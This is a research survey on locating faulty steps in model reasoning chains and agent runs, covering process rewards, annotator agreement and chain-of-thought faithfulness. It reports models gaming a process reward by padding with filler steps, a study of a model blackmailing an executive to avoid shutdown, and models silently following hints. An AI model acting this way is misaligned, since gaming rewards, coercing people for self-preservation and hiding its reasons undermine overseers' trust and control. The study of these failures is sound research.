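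Setlur and colleagues judge a reward by whether it helps the model reach correct answers, rather than by whether it identifies correct steps, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps while it searches for an answer. They also show that adding a model's own credits to its outcome reward produces the same kind of training update as the outcome reward alone, because the outcome reward already favours, on average, the steps that raise the model's chance of success.

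They therefore take the credits from a different model, called a prover. The prover should be able to distinguish between the trained model's steps, and its credits shouldn't conflict too much with the trained model's own. It doesn't have to be stronger, and some weaker provers helped a stronger model improve. In their experiments, training with these credits was five to six times as sample-efficient as training with an outcome reward model, and raised accuracy by more than 6%. But a prover's credits describe what would happen if the prover took over, so a credit can be useful for training and still be the wrong explanation of why the trained model failed.

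How a training method combines step scores also matters. Conventional reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, usually discounting rewards that are further away. Cheng and colleagues found that this made training collapse almost immediately when the rewards came from a process reward model. The models learned to write introductory "thinking" steps, which scored well, and never solved the problem. For example, if a true step earns 0.5 and a false one −0.5, a chain with ten idle but true steps and one false step earns a total of 4.5 despite the false step.

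Cheng and colleagues instead use the lowest score, which in this case is −0.5. If r_t is the reward for step t and w is the step with the lowest reward, the return for step t in a chain of n steps is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

With this method, padding a solution can no longer hide a bad step. In the experiments, it achieved results comparable to training on checked final answers with about 30% as many training steps. The best model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the experiments also used checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

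The formula can give quite a wrong account of a single failure. Suppose a reward model gives the misread ticket fee the lowest score. Steps 1, 2 and 3 then all receive the same penalty, and the missed check receives none. Cheng and colleagues justify penalising earlier steps by saying that those steps lead the model to write the worst one. But "5 × 40 = 200" is true and doesn't make the model more likely to misread the fee.

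Training can tolerate such mistakes because it averages over many chains. In the ticket model, credits based on value assign no blame to the misread fee in the failed chain, because the discount was already wrong. But the discount is right in 80% of the chains where the model misreads the fee, and there the misreading lowers the chance of success by 0.375. The average drop is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30, the same as for the wrong discount. Over many chains, training would therefore discourage both mistakes equally.

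Errors that always go in the same direction don't average out. If false steps are regularly labelled correct because a later check in the rollout repairs them, more data of the same kind will train a reward model to score them as correct with more confidence. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that steps labelled correct on the basis of very few successful rollouts behave like wrong steps with their labels reversed, and that they harm training.

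It is less clear how many wrong labels training can tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable graders in reinforcement learning, reports that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. These figures concern graders in general, so they don't set a minimum accuracy for step labels. The review also finds that wrong labels behave much like random noise if the model cannot exploit them for extra reward. A label that approves padding is more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce more padding.

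## How far experts and automated judges agree on the faulty step

If a failure really has a single faulty step, experts who read the same chain separately should usually name the same one. A training method can use labels from many runs, but someone who wants to know why a particular run failed has only that run's label, and a second expert might have chosen a different step.

### Measuring agreement

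The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two people give the same label. When there are few labels, this overstates how well they agree, because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two experts read 100 failed ticket chains, and each blames the discount in 50, the fee in 30 and the missed check in 20. If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, they would still match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

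Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck when there are two annotators. If p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two experts matched on 69 chains, kappa would be (0.69 − 0.38) / 0.62 = 0.5.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. If D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the labels,

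α = 1 − D_o / D_e

In the example, alpha is 1 − 0.31/0.62, which is again 0.5. Alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some skip cases, and it can count a small difference between their answers as less disagreement than a large one. By a common guideline, values of 0.8 or more are reliable, and values below 0.667 are too low even for tentative conclusions.

### Physicists looking for the first false step

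*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study from September 2026, measured agreement on the first false step. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, for 237 solutions in all. The researchers chose the first false step over the step most responsible for the answer because identifying the most responsible step would have required a second, less reliable judgement about causes.

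An example in their annotation rules shows how far apart these two steps can be. In the problem, a body falls from height R. Step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, and the later steps use that value consistently. Annotators have to mark step 2, even though a separate mistake about a displacement in step 7 determines the answer.

In a pilot, six annotators independently judged 18 solutions, guided by nine worked examples and a training video. The figures are the share of labels on which two annotators agreed, averaged across pairs.

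| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 0.859 |
| Which step is the first error? | 0.434 |
| Which step, if a difference of one step counts as a match? | 0.643 |

Two annotators usually agreed that something was wrong but named the same step less than half the time. Some of the improvement in the last row comes from counting adjacent steps as agreement. In a ten-step solution, two people choosing steps at random would match exactly 10% of the time and come within one step of each other 28% of the time.

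The pilot also shows why raw agreement can mislead. Annotators rated how coherent each solution was, and 92.2% of the ratings were the same value, so two people could have agreed on most solutions without reading them. The researchers dropped this question, along with one about the type of error.

In their discussions, the annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. The researchers decided that trying an approach and abandoning it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

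For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated every solution and produced a second set of labels. The two sets agreed on the final answer for 95.6% of solutions and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. Where both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. These two figures give a kappa of about 0.43. The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label.

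Since the first false step is unique by definition, these disagreements show only that experts can struggle to find it.

In 24 of the 237 solutions, the final answer was right despite a false step. The researchers sorted these solutions by the role the false step played.

| Part played by the false step | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model repaired it or made it while exploring | 8 | The model gave the wrong rank for a quantum channel and calculated the right one several steps later |
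| It was a side claim that the answer did not need | 7 | The model misdescribed a wave's phase, but the question asked for its amplitude |
| It was a mathematical mistake that left the result unchanged | 7 | The same wrong factor appeared twice and cancelled out |
| It was a real failure in the argument for the answer | 2 | The model argued that a violin's resonance frequency fell because an amplitude fell |

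The violin answer was right by luck, because the mute in the question adds mass, which does lower the frequency. In the other 22 solutions, the argument for the answer still held despite the false step. Whether the first eight count as flawed depends largely on the rule about exploration, which annotators found hardest to agree on. The lead author had to decide where the error was in 16 of the 24 solutions.

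### Experts reading agents' runs

Agents' runs can take even longer to judge. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the 184 failures in Who&When, which took 84 hours in total. To judge a failed web search, for example, an expert had to visit the same pages and check whether they contained the information. The experts divided the runs between them, and each marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's labels.

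Only one expert gave each run its first label, so the study did not measure how often two experts would independently choose the same step. Their eventual consensus can't replace that measurement, because people who must agree on one label usually do. The written guideline also allowed "some subjectivity" and required the experts to choose an agent for every run, even if none had made an obvious mistake.

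Chen and colleagues measured agreement before their annotators discussed the TraceElephant runs. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step at which failure became inevitable, so the step labels fall just short of the guideline for tentative conclusions. Agreeing on the agent is easier partly because annotators who choose different steps may still blame the same agent. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because the paper says the runs were distributed evenly among three annotators, but alpha can be calculated only from runs that at least two people labelled.

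*TrajAudit* reports the highest agreement. Two annotators, each with three years of experience in software development, independently labelled the earliest decisive step in all 102 coding runs, with a kappa of 0.78. The runs average about 52 steps, so chance matches should be rare, and the two probably chose the same step in nearly 80% of runs. They followed a guideline they had written beforehand with a third expert, under which a step is an error only once the agent has settled on a wrong direction. Exploratory steps, which had divided the physicists, therefore don't count as errors.

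But the team had selected these runs for having exactly one failing test, so the kappa of 0.78 measures agreement on failures where a single earliest mistake was relatively easy to identify.

Agreement was much lower in MP-Bench, a dataset that In, Kim and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They hired three experts with five to more than ten years of AI experience, who each read all 289 runs and marked every step as right or wrong. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as wrong, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

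These shares make the disagreement look somewhat greater than it was between any two experts. In 1,000 such steps, the experts would make about 1,603 marks, and two colleagues could match each mark, for 3,206 possible matches. The 162 steps marked by all three experts would produce six matches each, and the 278 marked by two would produce two each, for a total of 1,528. So when one expert marked a step as wrong, a given colleague also did so about 48% of the time.

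| Source | What the annotators looked for | Annotators compared | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, pilot | First false step | Six people | 43.4% of labels match |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, main study | First false step | Physicists and a debate between models | 51.4% match where both named a step |
| Chen and colleagues | Step at which failure became inevitable | Three people | Alpha 0.64 |
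| *TrajAudit* | Earliest decisive step | Two people | Kappa 0.78 |
| In and colleagues | Every wrong action | Three people | All three marked 16.2% of the steps marked by anyone |

Agreement was highest where annotators had a strict written rule for choosing one step, and lowest where they had none. A strict rule probably helps, because it settles questions that annotators would otherwise answer differently. But the runs also differed in difficulty and in how researchers selected them, and none of these studies compared annotators with and without a rule on the same runs. A rule is also not enough on its own, since annotators in the physics pilot had a shared definition and worked examples but still matched on fewer than half the steps.

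### How accurate automated judges are

When Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When in 2025, their best method for finding the faulty step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. It showed GPT-4o the log one step at a time and stopped at the first step the model judged mistaken. Showing GPT-4o the whole log at once worked better for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but it found the faulty step less often than random guessing would.

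Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, and was close to zero for every method on runs of 93 to 130 steps. The verdicts were more useful when combined across runs, because errors in individual runs partly cancelled out. In the dataset's hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that was most often responsible.

On TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' best method reruns a few steps from each suspected mistake. Also using GPT-4o, it reached 33.3% accuracy in identifying the faulty step and 66.7% in identifying the agent at fault. In these tests, the judge was given the correct answer or the results of the software tests. Without that information, accuracy on the step fell to 27.6%.

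Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to inputs missing from the Who&When logs. Without them, a reader may be unable to tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never saw it. By their analysis, the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When failures. When they removed the inputs and the system descriptions from their own logs, the accuracy of a judge that only read the log fell from 30% to 17%.

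In October 2026, Deng and colleagues reported a score of 52.7% on Who&When. Their method traces which earlier steps each step used information from, then has a model compare the possible sources of the failure. That score came from the best model, and two others scored 48.9% and 50.0% with the same method. The strongest of seven earlier methods scored between 39% and 44%, depending on the model.

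The 14.2% from 2025 is an average that weights the two parts of Who&When equally, although one has more than twice as many runs. Weighting every run equally gives about 16.5%, which is fairer to compare with the 2026 results. Newer models account for some of the improvement. The three methods from 2025 scored between 15% and 38% when Deng and colleagues ran them on 2026 models.

With one model, the simplest of those methods, reading the whole log at once, found the exact step in only 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. Part of this difference is luck, since many of the runs have ten steps or fewer. The judge may also have miscounted the turns, or preferred a step next to the one the experts chose. Exact-match scoring counts all these near misses as failures.

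Judges perform similarly on coding runs. In *TrajAudit*, a judge that hid most of the routine output and opened it only when needed found the exact step in 52.0% of runs, or 55.9% when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Giving the judge a correct solution lowered the 52.0% to 49.0%. The researchers suspect that the solution drew its attention to the final code and away from earlier planning mistakes.

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested judges on logs of very different lengths. On the 126 shorter runs in Who&When, GPT-5.5 scored 0.516 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.373. These scores exclude the longer, hand-built runs, so they are not directly comparable with those of Deng and colleagues. When the researchers pressed GPT-5.5 to challenge its answer and look for more evidence, its score fell to 0.437, because it had already read nearly everything and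 was more likely to abandon a correct answer.

The same instruction helped with longer logs, raising GPT-5.5's accuracy at finding the earliest harmful passage from 18% to 24% on 33 runs by research agents. Raj and colleagues add that reliable human labels are hard to establish for very long logs, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be annotators' errors.

Judges did no better on the physics solutions. Without the correct answer, eight models found the exact first false step in an average of 26.1% of the 107 flawed solutions. They missed the error altogether in about 38% of cases, placed it too late in 21% and too early in 15%. Counting neighbouring steps as correct raised the average to 37%, but correcting for chance removed the whole gain. When the researchers supplied an answer, the judges relied heavily on whether the solution's conclusion matched it.

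### Does the single label explain the low scores?

In and colleagues argue that the low scores on Who&When mostly reflect the benchmark's design. A judge gets no credit for naming a reasonable step if the annotators preferred another one. In their example, two analysts read the log correctly but blame different steps. One expects the agents to begin by searching the web and blames the step that departed from this plan. The other thinks that writing code first was acceptable and blames a later step.

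They therefore scored models by comparing two rankings of the steps in each run, one by how many experts had marked each step as wrong and the other by how often the model did so in three attempts. The score, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives most credit for getting the top of the list right, and a perfect match scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. The team conclude from such results that models can attribute failures effectively and that earlier benchmarks had hidden this ability.

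The scores show that the models' choices overlap with the experts', but not that the models are as good as experts, because nobody scored one expert's ranking against the others'. The measure also gives partial credit, so 0.44 can't be compared with an accuracy of 14.2%.

A more basic problem with using the experts' disagreement against single labels is that the annotation guide asked them to judge every action and mark every repetition of the same mistake, not to identify the step that decided the outcome. One expert might mark a clumsy search as wrong while another did not, even if both thought a later miscalculation had made the answer wrong. MP-Bench would count this as a disagreement, although both experts would have given the same single label.

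The 16.2% figure counts steps, not runs, so most runs could still have one step that stands out as the likely error. A run with six marked steps could have one that all three experts marked and five that they disagreed about. The run that In and colleagues use to illustrate their method has one step marked by all three experts, one marked by two, and two marked by only one expert each. A developer would reasonably start with the step that all three marked.

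The results on Who&When since 2025 also count against their explanation. The labels still name one step per run, yet accuracy has risen from 14.2% to 52.7%. If arbitrary labels had been the main obstacle, better methods and models could not have improved the score by so much. (Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of its labels in training, but that is unlikely to explain why methods using the same model score so differently.)

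The physics study provides a more direct test. In 19 solutions, the physicists and the debating models picked the same step, which also matched the final label. The judges' average accuracy on these was 38.2%, compared with 26.1% overall. Ambiguous labels may therefore lower the scores, but the judges still failed on most errors whose location was undisputed. The effect of ambiguity could be smaller than this difference suggests, since errors that everyone agrees on are probably also easier to find.

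Even so, In and colleagues are right that a single label limits what we can learn from a score. In the physics pilot, scoring one annotator's labels against another's would have given an average of 43.4%, so a judge that scored 40% would do almost as well as another annotator. The two *TrajAudit* annotators agreed on nearly 80% of runs, so a judge with 55.9% accuracy on those runs has clearly missed faulty steps that people can find. Who&When doesn't allow this comparison because each run had only one initial label. Some of its labels are also doubtful for other reasons, including those for the 25 runs in which no agent wrote the final answer.

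Automated judges do much better when researchers planted the error and so know where it is. On 300 runs with planted errors from Who&When Pro, a later dataset, the method of Deng and colleagues found the faulty step 80.3% of the time. Having the same model read the whole log at once scored 69.7%, compared with only 17.9% on the natural failures in Who&When.

This gap fits the view that natural failures often lack a single obvious origin. But the planted errors may also be easier to spot, and the runs in Who&When Pro are short, averaging 7.5 steps. The scoring was also more generous, since on some runs a judge could match any of several acceptable answers. The results don't show how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

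### What agreement under a convention can show

A strict enough rule can make annotators agree on almost anything. If they had to blame the longest step in every failed chain, they would agree perfectly and learn nothing about the failures. More sensible rules can also produce agreement, but each on a different step. In the ticket chain, annotators asked for the first false step would all choose step 2, those asked for the largest error in euros would all choose step 3, and those asked for the last chance to recover would all choose step 4.

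All three groups would also be right, because each rule identifies a real feature of the chain. Their agreement shows that the rules are clear enough to apply, but neither that agreement nor a higher kappa for one rule can establish which feature people should mean by "the faulty step".

To find out whether a convention identifies a cause, researchers need a test that doesn't depend on the annotators' opinions. The 30 successful corrections in *TrajAudit* came from such a test. They are better evidence about causes than the kappa of 0.78, since two annotators could share a mistaken theory of why a run failed.

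A judge can pick the same step as the annotators but disagree about what went wrong there. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the *TrajAudit* judge found the annotators' step in 55.9% of runs but gave an equivalent explanation in only 45.9%, so in at least 10% of runs it named the same step but described a different fault. A developer who relied only on the step number could repair the wrong thing.

Disagreement about which step is faulty is weak evidence that the question has no right answer, because people overlook things when they read long technical texts. Pairs of annotators in the physics pilot disagreed 7% of the time about whether a final answer was correct, but this does not suggest that those questions had several correct answers. The same researchers closely checked 99 reference answers supplied by experts and judged 16 of them wrong or physically defective.

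Giving the same experts the same runs again some months later could help distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. If they repeated their own labels and still differed from one another, they would probably have different views of what the agents should have done. If they often changed their labels, much of the disagreement would be noise. MP-Bench doesn't test its experts this way, but it does compare repeated runs of GPT-5.1, which disagreed with one another less than different models did. In and colleagues first treat the variation between runs of one model as a range of perspectives and later describe it as mostly random. The second description seems better, because a verdict that changes when the model samples different words doesn't necessarily reflect a different point of view.

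Even careful experts who never changed their minds would sometimes disagree. The analysts who disagree about whether to search the web or write code first have different standards for a good run, and they can't determine from the log which standard is right. The agents' operator could settle the matter by specifying which strategy the agents should follow. The analysts might then agree on a single faulty step, but only because the operator had decided what counts as a fault.

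## Whether the written steps produced the answer

Experts who agree on which step is faulty are judging only the written steps. If the model reached its answer some other way, the step they name can be wrong without being the cause of the model's wrong answer.

### False steps, influential steps and accurate reports

Suppose the ticket question included a remark that a friend thinks the total is 220 euros. A model could adopt 220 as its answer and then write steps that lead to it. "The discount is 10" would still be false, but correcting it might not change the answer, because the model could write different steps that also end at 220. The line would also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, since the friend's remark appears nowhere in the chain.

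Without the remark, the written 190 probably influences the answer, because the model reads it when it writes step 3. But the words around the number may not describe the computation that produced it.

Researchers call a chain faithful if it correctly describes the process behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the conclusion causally depend on the steps and that the steps leave out no important cause. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), faithful reasoning goes from the prompt through the chain to the answer, while an unfaithful model can also go straight from the prompt to the answer. A chain can contain enough information to determine the answer even if the model never used that information. For example, anyone who follows the five ticket steps will get 220, whether or not the friend's remark had already determined the model's answer.

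### Replacing a sentence and comparing the answers

In June 2025, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a chain influences the final answer. For a sentence S, they generated 100 rollouts from just after it and 100 from just before it, so that in the second set the model wrote a new sentence T in its place. They kept only the rollouts in which T differed in meaning from S, and compared the two sets of answers:

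importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

Here A is the final answer when S stays, A′ is the answer when T replaces it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log[P(a) / Q(a)], summed over all answers a

The measure is zero when the distributions are the same. The researchers converted each sentence into a list of numbers and counted two sentences as different in meaning if the similarity between their lists was below the median for the dataset.

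The filter matters because a model often repeats itself when it regenerates a step. If the ticket model regenerates step 3, it misreads the fee again half the time, and those rollouts don't show what happens without the misreading.

Under this method, step 3 has high counterfactual importance despite its zero credit. With the original sentence, the model answers 220 in 75% of rollouts and 186, the correct answer, in the rest. With a correct reading of the fee, it answers 196 in 75% and 186 in the rest. Step 3 gets no credit because the chance of a correct answer stays at 25%, but its importance is high because the most common answer changes from 220 to 196.

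Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model backtracked, were more important on average than those that recalled facts or did calculations. A calculation often follows almost automatically from an earlier plan, so regenerating it changes little. Most of the calculations were routine, so their average importance doesn't show that a particular miscalculation is harmless.

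In one of the correct chains, the model had to find how many binary digits represent the base-16 number 66666. It first multiplied the five digits by four binary digits each and got 20, but the right answer is 19 because the first digit needs only three. Expected accuracy fell until sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model hadn't done the conversion at that point.

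Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that this divergence can be large merely because probability moves between irrelevant answers. It also doesn't reveal whether a sentence made the model's actual answer more or less likely. They instead measure how much a step changes the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave, which they call its self-advantage. For the ticket chain, that answer is 220:

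| Step | Change in the chance of a correct answer | Change in the chance of answering 220 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the subtotal | 0 | 0 |
| 2, the discount | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| 3, the fee | 0 | +0.375 |
| 4, the check | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 5, the answer | 0 | 0 |

The discount did most to make the answer wrong, but the fee did most to make it 220. So even when we know every probability, the main reason the model failed can differ from the main reason it gave this particular answer.

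Step 1 gets zero in both columns because the model always gets it right, although a different subtotal would have made everything after it wrong. Du and colleagues accept that a step can be logically necessary and still add nothing to what one could already predict about the model.

They also found that few steps matter much by this measure. In chains from a small model without its extended reasoning mode, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the probability of the eventual answer by 10 percentage points or more. When the same model used extended reasoning and got the answer wrong, the probability of that wrong answer had risen gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. Without extended reasoning, sudden rises were slightly more common. Looking for one influential step therefore suits some wrong answers, but for most of those in extended chains, an investigator would have to choose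 among many small effects.

### Ideas that return after removal

Deleting a false idea from one step may achieve little if the model writes it again later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from October 2025, measures this with a count called resilience:

1. Remove a sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Look through the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the one removed.
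3. If it is similar enough, add one to the count, move to that sentence and remove it too.
4. Stop when the idea no longer returns, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The researchers then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears. If T_j is the sentence at position j of the new continuation,

importance++(S_i) = D_KL[p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

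This avoids underestimating the effect of an idea that the model would have restored anyway. But continuations that never mention the idea may be unusual in other ways, and those differences could account for some of the measured effect.

Macar and colleagues tested the method on a fictional scenario in which a model learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They studied chains that ended in blackmail. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" stopped reappearing after about one to four removals and had almost no effect on the decision, though a reader looking for the faulty step might well choose one. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation as a motive, because they examined only the models' text and not their internal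 workings.

In the ticket chain, a misreading that the model makes with probability p returns p/(1 − p) times on average, which is once for the fee and 0.25 times for the discount. If the model misread the fee 95% of the time, the misreading would return 19 times on average. Blaming step 3 would then be true but unhelpful, because the model would have made the same mistake in nearly any chain it wrote. When a mistake keeps returning, the model's tendency to make it is as much at fault as the step where it appeared.

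Independent attempts at the same question can also reveal such tendencies. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) calls an error stubborn if most attempts give the same wrong answer, and treats it as a conceptual flaw instead of a random slip. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) counts how often wrong answers repeat across 24 attempts. The ticket model's errors are not stubborn in this sense, since its most common wrong answer, 210, appears in only 30% of attempts. But the misread fee contributes to five-sixths of its wrong answers, and the wrong discount to only a third. A developer who looked at many attempts would fix the fee first, even though the discount is the first false step in this chain.

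High resilience doesn't show whether the tendency was there from the start or was created by earlier text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) gives an example of each. When restarted from the same point, a small model derived the same wrong condition two or three more times before identifying the mistake, while its larger teacher model corrected the mistake immediately. But the larger model also got stuck when it started from a later point, after the small model had repeated its faulty reasoning several times. Comparing restarts from the original question with restarts from partway through the chain would help distinguish the two cases.

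### How much the first step decides

The first step may deserve special attention if early text can trap a model. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two reasoning models and sampled 64 chains for each of 60 competition mathematics questions. They treated everything before the model's first "Alternatively" as the first step, stopped the model there and asked for an answer. They then compared this early answer with the model's answer after the full chain.

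Among questions that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower when the early answer was wrong. The correlation between early and final correctness was 0.60. But an early answer can be wrong even when the first step is true, because the model may not have got far enough. Hard questions also tend to make both answers wrong. When the researchers grouped questions by difficulty, the drop still ranged from 33% for the easiest group to 43% for the hardest, but difficulty varied widely within each group.

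A second experiment changed the first step directly. The researchers took the model's own correct conclusion, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new chain. In another version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. This is strong evidence that a wrong number near the start can mislead a model. But an almost complete solution with a wrong result is an unusual first step, and the experiment didn't place the same text later in the chain for comparison.

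Accuracy fell less when the mistakes were more natural. The team collected 53 flawed first steps that two DeepSeek models had failed to recover from, and gave them to eight models. Most models scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than with the question alone. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, scored 47.2% and was unaffected.

These first steps are also long, averaging 1,355 tokens. The whole ticket chain would count as one first step under this definition, because the model never writes "Alternatively". The result suggests that a model's first attempt has a large influence, but it doesn't locate the fault within that attempt.

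In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through a correct chain and let the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 33.5%, 27.4% and 22.5% of cases respectively. Early errors did modestly more harm, partly because more steps remained in which the model could build on them.

### The evidence on faithfulness

Jia and Mu's main finding is that the chain's influence on the answer depends on the task. The table gives the share of continuations in which a planted error led to a wrong answer.

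| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On easy mathematics, Gemma usually continued as if the error weren't there. On a hard arithmetic task, the same kind of numerical change led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high, since human annotators found a share of 24% in a random sample where automatic labeling gave 44%. The share was still the highest of the three tasks.

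In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answer from a model's internal activations, and had another language model judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On general knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answer long before the text indicated it, so the models had apparently settled on an answer but kept writing as if they were still working it out. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text indicated the answer about as early as the probes could predict it, while GPT-OSS's text still lagged noticeably behind the probes.

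The strongest evidence that chains contain unused steps comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer moved, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The first test shows whether the answer needs the step, and the second shows whether the step can support the answer on its own. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less, meaning they had almost no effect. Some of these steps were self-checks, so a model could write a correct check and then ignore it. If step 4 of the ticket chain were an ignored check of this kind, it would be wrong to call it a missed chance to recover, because no real check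 took place.

A step may score low because it misreports the model's reasoning or because it is redundant. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed steps that could be replaced without making the solution invalid. This cut the average solution to a grade-school problem from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The removed steps may have described the calculation correctly but added nothing to the other steps.

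Tests that insert errors also have a general weakness in that the model may treat text it didn't write differently from its own. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences had little effect on the decision, whereas sentences the model produced at the same point could eliminate the blackmail. On mathematics problems, however, handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan more often than its own sentences did, so this weakness may matter less there.

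Several results support the view that the written steps help produce the answer. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes also detected large changes in the expected answer. They had less success matching individual sentences to individual changes, so this is better evidence about whole chains than about single steps. The most relevant result on failures comes from Du and colleagues, whose models favoured the eventual wrong answer from the first step onward in only 1–3% of wrong responses without extended reasoning, and in 12.4% with it. In most failed chains, then, the outcome was not yet settled when the model began to write.

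Differences in problem difficulty explain much of the apparent conflict. A model can ignore its chain when it could have answered without one, but it has to rely on the written steps when the problem is too hard to solve without them. Failures are more common on hard problems, so the chains that evaluators examine probably influence the answer more than an average chain does. But the same question becomes easier as models improve, and Boppana and colleagues could predict larger models' answers earlier in the chain.

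Experiments with hints show that influence still doesn't guarantee an accurate report. Jia and Mu cite earlier work in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Du and colleagues gave a small model moral questions and found at least one influential step in 58% of its chains. When they added a remark suggesting an answer, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the remark 95% of the time.

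Macar and colleagues took reasoning chains from multiple-choice questions in which a model had followed a wrong hint without mentioning it, and gave increasingly long parts of them to the same model without the hint. The longer the part, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The text therefore influenced the answer, usually through many small biases rather than one sudden jump. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often with the hint than without it, so part of the bias lay in doubts it didn't raise. They call this "nudged reasoning" and warn that it may be hard to pinpoint a single lie in it, and there may be no single faulty step to find either.

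Looking inside the model doesn't yet settle whether the written steps produced the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds that the internal concepts that drive an answer don't always appear in the written chain, even when the chain and the model's direct answer use largely the same concepts.

### Which kinds of blame survive an unfaithful chain

A chain doesn't have to be faithful to be judged as an argument. "The discount is 10" is false regardless of what happened inside the model, and it would mislead a student who copied the solution. Labeling the first false step is therefore still valid even if the model had reached 220 before writing any steps.

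Experiments that correct a step and run the model again also remain valid, as long as researchers treat them as measuring the text's effect on the answer. If the model's answer of 220 was already fixed, correcting step 2 would leave it unchanged, and the experiment would show that the step was not decisive. The same applies to rollout values and replays of an agent's steps, neither of which assumes that the model's stated reasons are true.

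A judge that only reads the chain has no such protection. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the influential steps from the text, and the best model scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the data. Models trained specifically for the task reached roughly half the achievable score on wrong answers. They may have done so partly by learning that the step stating the final answer is often influential, which is little help in finding where the error began.

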